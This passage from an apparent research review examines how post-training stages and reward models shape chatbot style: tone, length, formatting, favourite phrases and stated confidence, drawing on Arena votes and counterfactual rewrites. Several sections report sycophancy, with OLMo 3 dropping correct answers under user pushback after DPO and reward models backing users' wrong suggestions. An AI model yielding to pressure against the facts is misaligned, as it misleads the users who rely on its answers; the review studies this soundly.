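Even a careful comparison of base and chat models measures the combined effect of all post-training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words in text from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in text from the instruct version, and attributes the drop to Meta's RLHF. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the instruct version also went through supervised fine-tuning.

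To tell which stage of training caused a change, researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Few developers publish them. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, as a notable exception. The institute's Tülu 3 models also come with checkpoints.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues used these checkpoints to study sycophancy. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, made little difference.

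The increase came from DPO, but not because anyone preferred agreeable answers. In about half of the preference pairs, the preferred answer was whichever one came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer came from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between the two models mattered more than the preferred answers did. Hardly any of the training examples involved a user correcting the model.

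In the official Tülu 3 models, where an AI judge had picked the preferred answers from a varied pool, DPO slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues retrained the same model on pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate of sycophancy more than doubled. DPO evidently doesn't push a model in a fixed direction. Tone could easily change in the same way. If the model that writes the preferred answers is more cheerful than the one that writes the rejected answers, DPO could pass on the cheerfulness even though nobody rated it.

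In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) used different methods to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then scored the summaries with a sentiment classifier. The variance of the scores was 0.210 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.168 after DPO and 0.121 after RLHF, with β = 0.1 for both DPO and RLHF. The summaries had become more alike in tone, with fewer strongly positive or negative ones. The average tone can stay the same while this happens, so a study should report both the average and the spread.

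With RLHF, however, the variance fell from 0.184 at β = 0.05 to 0.073 at β = 0.2, which is hard to believe. A larger β pulls the model more strongly towards its starting point, so the variance should have stayed closer to 0.210. Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the penalty suppresses emotional language, but that is hard to reconcile with what the penalty does.

Checkpoints from a single sequence of training stages can't fully separate the stages' effects, because each stage starts from the result of the last. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models in five ways: with supervised fine-tuning alone, or with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order. Published checkpoints rarely include such alternatives. They allow only observational comparisons because the data and the training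 method change together, a limit that *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) acknowledges in its own OLMo 2 results. Developers may also make other adjustments at the same time. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that controlling for length during DPO made answers substantially shorter, which could change VADER's compound score even if the tone stayed the same.

Open models may also lack the habit that a researcher wants to explain. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin version of the "not X but Y" construction in text from 12 checkpoints of five open model families. Ten of the checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times in human writing and 2.4 to 8.7 times in models available through commercial services. Comparing those ten checkpoints could not show where the commercial models picked up the habit.

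### Other causes of a positive style

A chat model can sound positive for reasons other than preference training, the most basic being that human language is itself positive. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected human ratings of 100,000 words from 24 bodies of text in 10 languages and found a lean towards positive words, among rare words as well as common ones. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, had found the same for more than 10,000 frequent English words. A score above zero is therefore not evidence that preference training made a model positive. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), the average VADER score per sentence was 0.135 for human texts, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o, so only GPT-4o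 scored much higher than the human texts. Comparing a chat model with its base model controls for the positivity of human language, because both learned from it.

The right human baseline depends on the kind of text. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) cites one study in which AI-written news contained less fear and anger than human-written news, and another in which AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human-written ones.

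Supervised fine-tuning is another possible cause, since the example answers may already be cheerful. If so, the tone will appear at the checkpoint before preference training begins. Other chatbots may have written some of those answers, as in the supervised data for OLMo 3 Instruct, which included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. To test whether the tone came from the chatbot answers, a developer would have to keep the prompts, replace the answers with human-written ones, and retrain the model. The best available way to check the effect of chatbot text in pretraining is to compare recent models with an older base model such as davinci-002, although it differs from them in many other ways.

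The last possible cause is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a one-line instruction and with a long, leaked ChatGPT system prompt. With the long prompt, the model's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short one, even though its training had not changed. Researchers can isolate the system prompt's effect by running the same checkpoint with and without it, but users of a commercial app usually can't remove it.

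### A design for a sound test of tone

A developer with an open base model could combine these precautions as follows.

1. Write 400 prompts that supply all the facts, half of them calling for good news and half for bad news. Have a person write a flat answer to each.
2. Fine-tune the base model on example answers and save a checkpoint. From that checkpoint, train one version with DPO on raters' choices, one with DPO on the same pairs with randomly shuffled labels, and one by imitating only the preferred answers.
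3. Give every version the same plain-text prompts without a system prompt. Run the fine-tuned versions in their chat format too, with no prefilled opening.
4. Leave out any prompt on which one of the versions fails to give a usable answer, and report how many there were.
5. Score the valence of each sentence with two unrelated instruments, without telling an AI judge which version wrote it. Subtract the score of the flat answer to remove the effect of the topic. Have people rate a sample as a check.
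6. Repeat the training several times with different random seeds.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and 0 means as flat as the human-written answer):

| Version | Good news | Bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Then DPO with shuffled labels | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Then imitation of preferred answers | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
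| Then DPO on raters' choices | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The finished model is 0.25 points more positive than the base model. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 0.15 of this and preference training for 0.10. When the raters' labels are shuffled, preference training adds only 0.01, so nearly all of the 0.10 depends on what the raters chose. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers adds 0.04, which suggests the rest comes from the contrast with the rejected answers.

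Such differences are meaningful only if they are large relative to the noise. If the difference between two versions varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average difference over 400 prompts is 0.02. An average difference of 0.10 is then clear, one of 0.04 is borderline, and one of 0.01 could be chance. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty that this standard error doesn't include.

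The averages also don't show where the change happened. Preference training added 0.16 points on bad news and only 0.04 on good news, so the finished model would use almost as warm a tone for a rejection as for an award.

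## Which styles do human raters and reward models prefer?

Whether preference training makes a model cheerful depends largely on what people and the reward models that stand in for them already prefer. One large record of people's preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. The site ranks models from these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which here scores each model instead of each answer.

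A model can earn a high score because its answers are right, or because they are long and nicely laid out. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate these causes by adding style to the formula:

P(left answer wins) = sigmoid(s_left − s_right + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …)

Here s is a model's score, each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature of style, and each c is a coefficient that the regression estimates along with the scores. For length, z is the difference in token count divided by the two answers' combined count. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Dividing by the combined count makes the same 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short, where they matter more. If longer answers tend to win no matter which model wrote them, the coefficient for length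 is positive, and the regression lowers the score of a model that wins partly through length.

The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length had a much larger coefficient than headers, lists or bold text.

### What Arena's votes show about tone

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and tone to the regression. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and assign the chatbot's tone to one of five classes:

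- very positive: extremely enthusiastic, excited or cheerful
- positive: friendly, supportive, slightly cheerful
- neutral: calm and factual, with little emotion
- negative: slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated
- very negative: angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive

Chen and colleagues instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and to judge the chatbot's manner, not how pleasant the subject was. They then ran the regression with and without length and layout as variables.

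| Feature | Coefficient with length and layout included | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Answers with a positive tone win more often, but the coefficient for length is about eight times as large as the one for a very positive tone. Controlling for length and layout shrinks the coefficient for very positive answers by about a third and the one for positive answers by almost half. Part of the apparent advantage of cheerful answers therefore comes from being longer or more heavily formatted. This could be an overcorrection, because encouragement takes up words, and if voters like encouragement,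 some of its effect may be attributed to length. Emojis did not improve an answer's chances of winning.

When the regression included style and tone, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the Arena ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the public version the same prompts and had an AI annotator compare the two versions' answers. The annotator judged the experimental version more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs, and it was wordier just as often. A developer who wanted to climb the ranking might well have entered such a version, but the comparison can't show why Meta did.

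Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beat every other tone. Each percentage is how often the row's tone beat the column's tone.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | | 45% |
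| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. This lead is sizeable, because even a 57% preference can grow into a strong tendency during training. Most of the advantage comes from being positive at all, since very positive answers beat positive ones only 55% of the time.

Very negative answers unexpectedly beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and rewarded the chatbot that complied. They interpret the whole table as showing a general preference for emotional answers over dry ones. That doesn't explain why answers classed as negative, which also express some emotion, lost to every other class, including the neutral one. A preference for friendly answers and a dislike of dismissive ones would explain more of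 the table.

### Why the votes can't show that tone was the cause

The table would look the same if voters ignored tone and always chose the more complete answer, as long as the very positive answer was the more complete one in 64% of its contests with neutral answers.

The roasts are a real example of this problem. A savage answer to "Roast me" wins because it does what the user asked, and the request calls for a savage tone. Negative answers may do so badly for a similar reason. Refusals can easily sound dismissive, and users dislike them whatever their tone.

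The regression partly controls for the strength of each model by giving every model its own score. If a strong model is always cheerful, its strength goes into that score and not into the coefficient for cheerfulness. But the regression doesn't account for a model being more cheerful on the questions it answers well. The percentages in the table of tones don't control for model strength at all, so if the best models of early 2025 were also the most expressive, cheerful answers would win more often for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that positive tone may go along with better answers. Li and colleagues had said the same about length, and had planned randomised trials to settle the question.

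A broader look at Arena votes makes tone seem less important. Findeis and colleagues took 10,000 conversations from the summer of 2024 and had an AI annotator decide which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits. They measured how well each trait matched the votes with a number they call strength:

strength = (2a − 1) × r

Here r is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers, and a is the share of those pairs in which voters chose the answer with more of it. If a trait distinguished every pair and voters chose the answer with more of it 55% of the time, its strength would be 0.10. The five strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), giving examples (0.10) and making confident statements (0.10). "Is more optimistic" and "uses a more enthusiastic tone" were on the list of traits but not in the top five,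 so neither can have scored above 0.10. Voters tended to reject answers that were concise, evasive or open about their own limitations.

Findeis and colleagues point out that these figures are also correlations. They come from a later period than the tone study, when chatbots had become more expressive. Preferences about tone also vary with the setting. In PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations focused on controversial topics, people preferred more polite and less casual answers than Arena voters did.

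### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can get around these problems with counterfactual pairs. They can ask a language model to rewrite an answer so that it is, say, more positive, and then check whether a reward model's score goes up. But language models usually change more than they are told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o also corrected typing errors while rewriting, even though its instructions were to change nothing else. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then mix the effect of tone with the effect of better spelling.

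They solve this by rewriting twice. The model first makes a negative answer positive, then makes the result negative again. The researcher ignores the original and compares the two rewrites, both of which have corrected spelling. This works as long as the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score in either version.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward model's score. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. Comparing average scores then made it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the score, and so did comparing originals with single rewrites. The double rewrite correctly gave an effect close to zero.

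Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to compare reward models with people on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They took 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, these came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared to classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language research, where a vague answer is clearly worse. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to increase the feature, and then rewrote it again to reduce the feature. Three people judged every pair, and the majority decided. (The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those required expertise.)

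They then scored the pairs with four reward models, all of which had learned from the same collection of preference data. On average, the reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features differed a great deal:

- **Structure:** The reward models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs. People chose it about equally often, and the disagreement was only about 13%.
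- **Length:** The reward models favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people in 33.7%.
- **Jargon:** The reward models favoured the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%.
- **Vagueness:** The reward models favoured the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did.
- **Sycophancy:** People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often.

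On jargon and vagueness, the disagreement was above 50%, so random guessing would have matched the human majority at least as well. The disagreement on sycophancy, about 41%, is harder to interpret because the human judges agreed with each other about as often as if they had chosen at random, and no reward model could reliably match a majority like that. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous verdict as full agreement and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. By this measure, the judges of the sycophancy pairs reached 74%, and three people choosing at random would reach 75% on average. The comparison is rough because the judges could also declare a tie.

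Unlike the reward models, language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer in about 75 to 85% of pairs. This matters because many developers now use AI judges in place of human raters. Findeis and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in another dataset, in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same answers. The preference for verbosity had a strength of about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo.

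Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. Raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. A reward model could have learned to use both features as signs of quality. In the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. People slightly disliked these features on average, while the reward model favored them, so Bharadwaj and colleagues understate the difference when they describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's.

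The training data is probably only part of the explanation. A 54.4% preference for jargon is small, and raters may have picked the answers with jargon because they were better in other ways. Reward models also inherit some quirks from the language models they are built from.

### Confident wording and agreement

Raters can also mistake a confident manner for accuracy. In an early demonstration, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and they missed more of them in the assertive answers. With the cautious answers, they reported more factual errors than in answers written without special instructions, although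 the researchers' own check found fewer. (Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.)

Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness could raise ratings, or good answers could seem more assertive. Refusals may also explain part of the correlation. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in a related experiment refusing lowered an answer's rating more than anything else did.

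The experiment also shows that confidence is hard to separate from cheerfulness. The instruction to be assertive led Llama 2 to open a sloe gin recipe by calling the drink delicious and perfect for any occasion. Hosking and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as a rough measure of assertiveness. A rater who rewards confidence may therefore end up rewarding enthusiasm.

Reward models still penalise uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a major benchmark and an older one based on DeBERTa, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to factual and mathematical questions. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong in the same way, all five models tended to score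 the confident version higher, although the hedged one is less misleading.

This is a preference for certainty, which is different from optimism. For the grant application, it would favor "you will get funded" and "you will not get funded" equally, and would disadvantage an honest answer that the outcome is unclear.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward models favour agreement with the user. They kept only questions where a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often the reward model then favoured the user's suggestion.

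| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. Even the best of these models abandoned an answer it had ranked first about a quarter of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always supported users who were right, but it also supported most users who were wrong. The answers contained no flattery or warmth, so neither can explain these results.

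### Length, familiar phrasing and answer order

Length is the best-known bias of reward models, but some models favor longer answers and others shorter ones. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of similar length, and then with wordier versions of the correct answers. The rewording raised the correct answers' average length from 171 words to 477. The DeBERTa model could hardly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, yet it usually preferred the long correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

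Even the older preference for length may be weaker than people thought. Reber and colleagues measured it with double rewrites and found that it was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested, because long answers also tend to be better in other ways. This is consistent with the 60.1% preference for length that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, which is modest compared with the 89.5% for structure.

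Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the styles of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how much more probable it was under one language model than under the median of nine others, and compared this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squaring these figures suggests that the typical effect explains about 1% of the variation in rewards and the largest ones 4 to 16%. If one of the favoured models writes cheerfully, its cheerfulness could raise the reward as part of a familiar style, but Fein and colleagues didn't test for this.

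Finally, the order of the answer options affected the scores, even though order has nothing to do with quality. When the researchers changed the correct option's position in a multiple-choice list, the results shifted by 2% to 28%, depending on the reward model.

### Positive words and positive tone

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments and pieces of computer code. Two models from the same developer favoured positive words. One gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", while the other put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The first model gave its lowest scores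 mostly to violent words and slurs, and the second mostly to scraps of code. Both also gave very low scores to ordinary words for some minority groups, perhaps because such words often occur in the rejected answers in the training data.

To check this more systematically, Christian and colleagues used word lists with human ratings of sentiment. The reward models scored positive words higher than negative ones, and in eight of the ten models the score was more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. But the question called for a positive word. When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher, so these results are not evidence that the models favour positive words regardless of the question.

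The reversal was incomplete, since only five of the ten models were more sensitive to differences among negative words when the question was about the worst thing. Raters are usually told to pick the better answer, not the worse one, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this could make reward models more sensitive to differences among good things than among bad ones. That is plausible, but they didn't compare reward models trained with different rater instructions. They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and in many of the models this held even after accounting for sentiment. One-word answers are also very different from the paragraphs that reward models usually score.

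Reber and colleagues also used their double rewrites to test how sentiment affects the scores of longer texts. Sentiment had a larger effect than a simple comparison suggested, the opposite of what they found for length. This is the best causal evidence that reward models respond to positivity, but the rewrites often changed more than the tone. An appendix gives ten randomly chosen examples from chatbot conversations, scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. The positive version scored higher in eight of them and tied with the negative version in one. The largest gap was for an answer about what a criminal justice degree enables people to do. The negative version said what it *doesn't* enable them to do, which makes it a bad answer. The next largest was for an answer recommending a fish soup, which one version called a "wonderful" example and the other a "disappointing" one.

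These examples also compare positive answers with negative ones, which few people want from a chatbot. For preference training, comparing cheerful answers with plain ones is more useful. Three of the ten originals were plain, helpful answers, including one about open burning and one about relaxation techniques. The cheerful rewrites of these three scored within 0.002 of the originals, while the negative rewrites scored between 0.008 and 0.052 lower than the cheerful ones. Three examples are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but they are consistent with a reward model that gives gloomy answers lower scores and scores cheerful and plain answers about the same.

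The evidence for a preference for positive tone is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a preference for structured layout, which Arena votes, training data and counterfactual pairs all support. Arena users vote for positive answers more often than neutral ones, and some of that advantage remains after correcting for length and layout. But none of these studies had people choose between a flat and a cheerful version of the same answer. The closest test used Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophancy pairs, in which one version agreed with the user and echoed their language. People chose that version about half the time.

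## Which habits of length, layout, wording and confidence follow training?

Raters' preferences affect a model's style only if training passes them on. Researchers have studied this step most closely for length, layout, wording and stated confidence. The best of their experiments set a standard for judging the evidence on tone.

### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied RLHF to Llama models with 7 billion parameters, using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with hidden instructions that made one of them worse, without any human judging them.

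| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

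To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the gain within groups was only 2% of the total, so nearly all of the gain came from writing more. The 2% is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

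For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as ordinary RLHF models did. The judges, which were language models simulating human raters, may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model gave longer texts than training for length did (141 tokens against 118), and these won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by adding description.

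"A Long Way to Go" traces the habit of writing longer answers mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. At least on Stack, changing the preference data shortened the answers. After the researchers balanced the pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before RLHF.

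Length is still a problem in recent work. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, increased the model's average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward corrected for length, the average after training was 1,178. Wang and colleagues report that length bias also affects reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning.

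But raters may not be responsible for all of this growth. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, cites evidence that GRPO itself lengthens answers, especially wrong ones, even when a program checks the results and nobody judges the style. Some of the doubling in Qwen3-8B could have the same cause. The corrected reward can't show whether it does, because it would hold down length whatever made the answers grow. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also favour shorter answers.

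### Lists and bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced a layout bias into a preference dataset. They removed every answer with the layout being tested, either bold text or lists, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had that layout. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on 200 other pairs for each layout.

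| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold text | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | | 79.5% |

The dataset had at most about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few may have been enough because none of the other pairs contained bold text and the added pairs all showed the same preference. In ordinary data, where bold answers win some comparisons and lose others, 500 extra pairs would probably have a smaller effect.

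When Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to choose the pairs for DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote more bold text and lists, and the size of the increase depended on which bias they had planted. Bold text and lists increased somewhat even with the reward model trained without planted pairs, so removing examples of a layout from the data did not make training neutral towards it.

They also tried two methods that keep scoring new answers as the model changes: PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and repeated rounds of DPO. Both produced stronger habits than a single round of DPO. One round on 20,000 prompts with freshly scored answers had about the same effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000. As the model uses more bold text, the reward model has more bold answers to favour in the next round.

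The evidence on emojis and exclamation marks is only correlational, because the researchers didn't deliberately introduce a preference for either. In Chatbot Arena data, 18.5% of preferred answers contained an exclamation mark, compared with 15.8% of rejected ones. GPT-4 favoured emojis in the datasets it judged, but people did not. When two versions of an answer differed only in their exclamation marks, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with them 80.5% of the time, while three of six open preference models usually chose the version without them. A developer who uses an AI judge could therefore pass on a stronger preference for exclamation marks than people have, or a preference against them, depending on the judge.

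### Favourite words

Soon after chatbots became popular, readers noticed that they overuse certain words, most famously "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and counted the words in the continuations. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the chat model, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The size of the increase for "nuanced" is very uncertain, because 0.6 per million means only one or two uses in a sample of 2.3 million words. Twenty-eight of 32 words that earlier research had listed as typical of AI writing were more common in the chat model.

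Juzek and Ward attribute the change to preference training because no other part of post-training is known to cause it. This argument is weak because the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning could have introduced the same words.

To test the link more directly, they asked people to choose between 30 pairs of short abstracts. The abstracts in each pair were similar in content and length, but one used many of the words that the chat model favours. The participants came mostly from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices. When that abstract contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time. The experiment left out "delve" because it had become notorious, so it provides no evidence about that word.

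Even the overall 52.4% could easily be due to chance. The main statistical test treats every choice as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for differences between participants and pairs, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The paper reports this analysis as highly significant because it compares the preference with zero instead of 50%.

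If the preference is real, training could amplify it. By the formula for the trained model's odds, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by 6.8 at β = 0.05. The 29-fold rise of "underscore" would need a β just below 0.03, which is small but within the usual range. The rise of "nuanced" must have another explanation, unless the raters who shaped Llama liked the word more than these participants did.

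### "Rather than" and "not X but Y"

Antithesis is the habit of making a claim by rejecting an alternative. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) focused on the phrase "rather than" in research papers about natural language processing. It appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026. GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times per 1,000 words when it wrote papers based on the titles and abstracts of papers from 2019.

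The researchers analysed four public preference datasets to see whether raters reward such phrases. The table shows how much a phrase multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen, after adjusting for length.

| Phrase | UltraFeedback (judged by GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (judged by GPT-4o) | HelpSteer2 (judged by people) | HelpSteer3 (judged by people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not only X but Y | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
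| not X but Y | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| rather than | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| X, not Y | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 |

An odds ratio of 1.24 means that an answer with the phrase would beat an otherwise equal answer about 55% of the time. "Not only X but Y" does well in all four datasets. Plain "not X but Y", which many readers regard as the typical chatbot phrase, is clearly favoured only in HelpSteer3, and the AI judges tended to reject it.

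These are correlations. An answer that says "rather than" may also draw more careful distinctions, and raters could be rewarding those. Four reward models also scored sentences with a "rather than" clause above versions with a neutral clause of the same length in about 70% of cases. But the clauses also differed in content, and all four models came from the same family.

If preference training causes the habit, it should become more common during that training. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested this with Tülu 3 8B and found no consistent increase after DPO. "Rather than" became slightly more common in papers based on 2019 abstracts (from 0.04 to 0.09 per 1,000 words) and less common in those based on 2026 abstracts (from 0.44 to 0.22). The model used the phrase only about 20 times at each stage, so the test could have missed a modest effect. But the low rates show that post-training doesn't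 always produce the habit.

Instructions can also encourage antithesis. In UltraFeedback, models wrote answers under randomly assigned instructions, such as to be honest or to be helpful. The instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and lowered those of "not only X but Y" by 32%, compared with the instruction to be helpful. Because the assignment was random, the instructions must have caused the difference, but this doesn't show that training for honesty has the same effect.

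Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that rejecting a stronger claim looks careful in a single answer and annoys readers only when they see it repeatedly. Raters who compare two answers at a time can't detect this effect of repetition. The same could be true of tone, since a reader who enjoys one cheerful opening may be tired of them after a hundred.

### Em dashes

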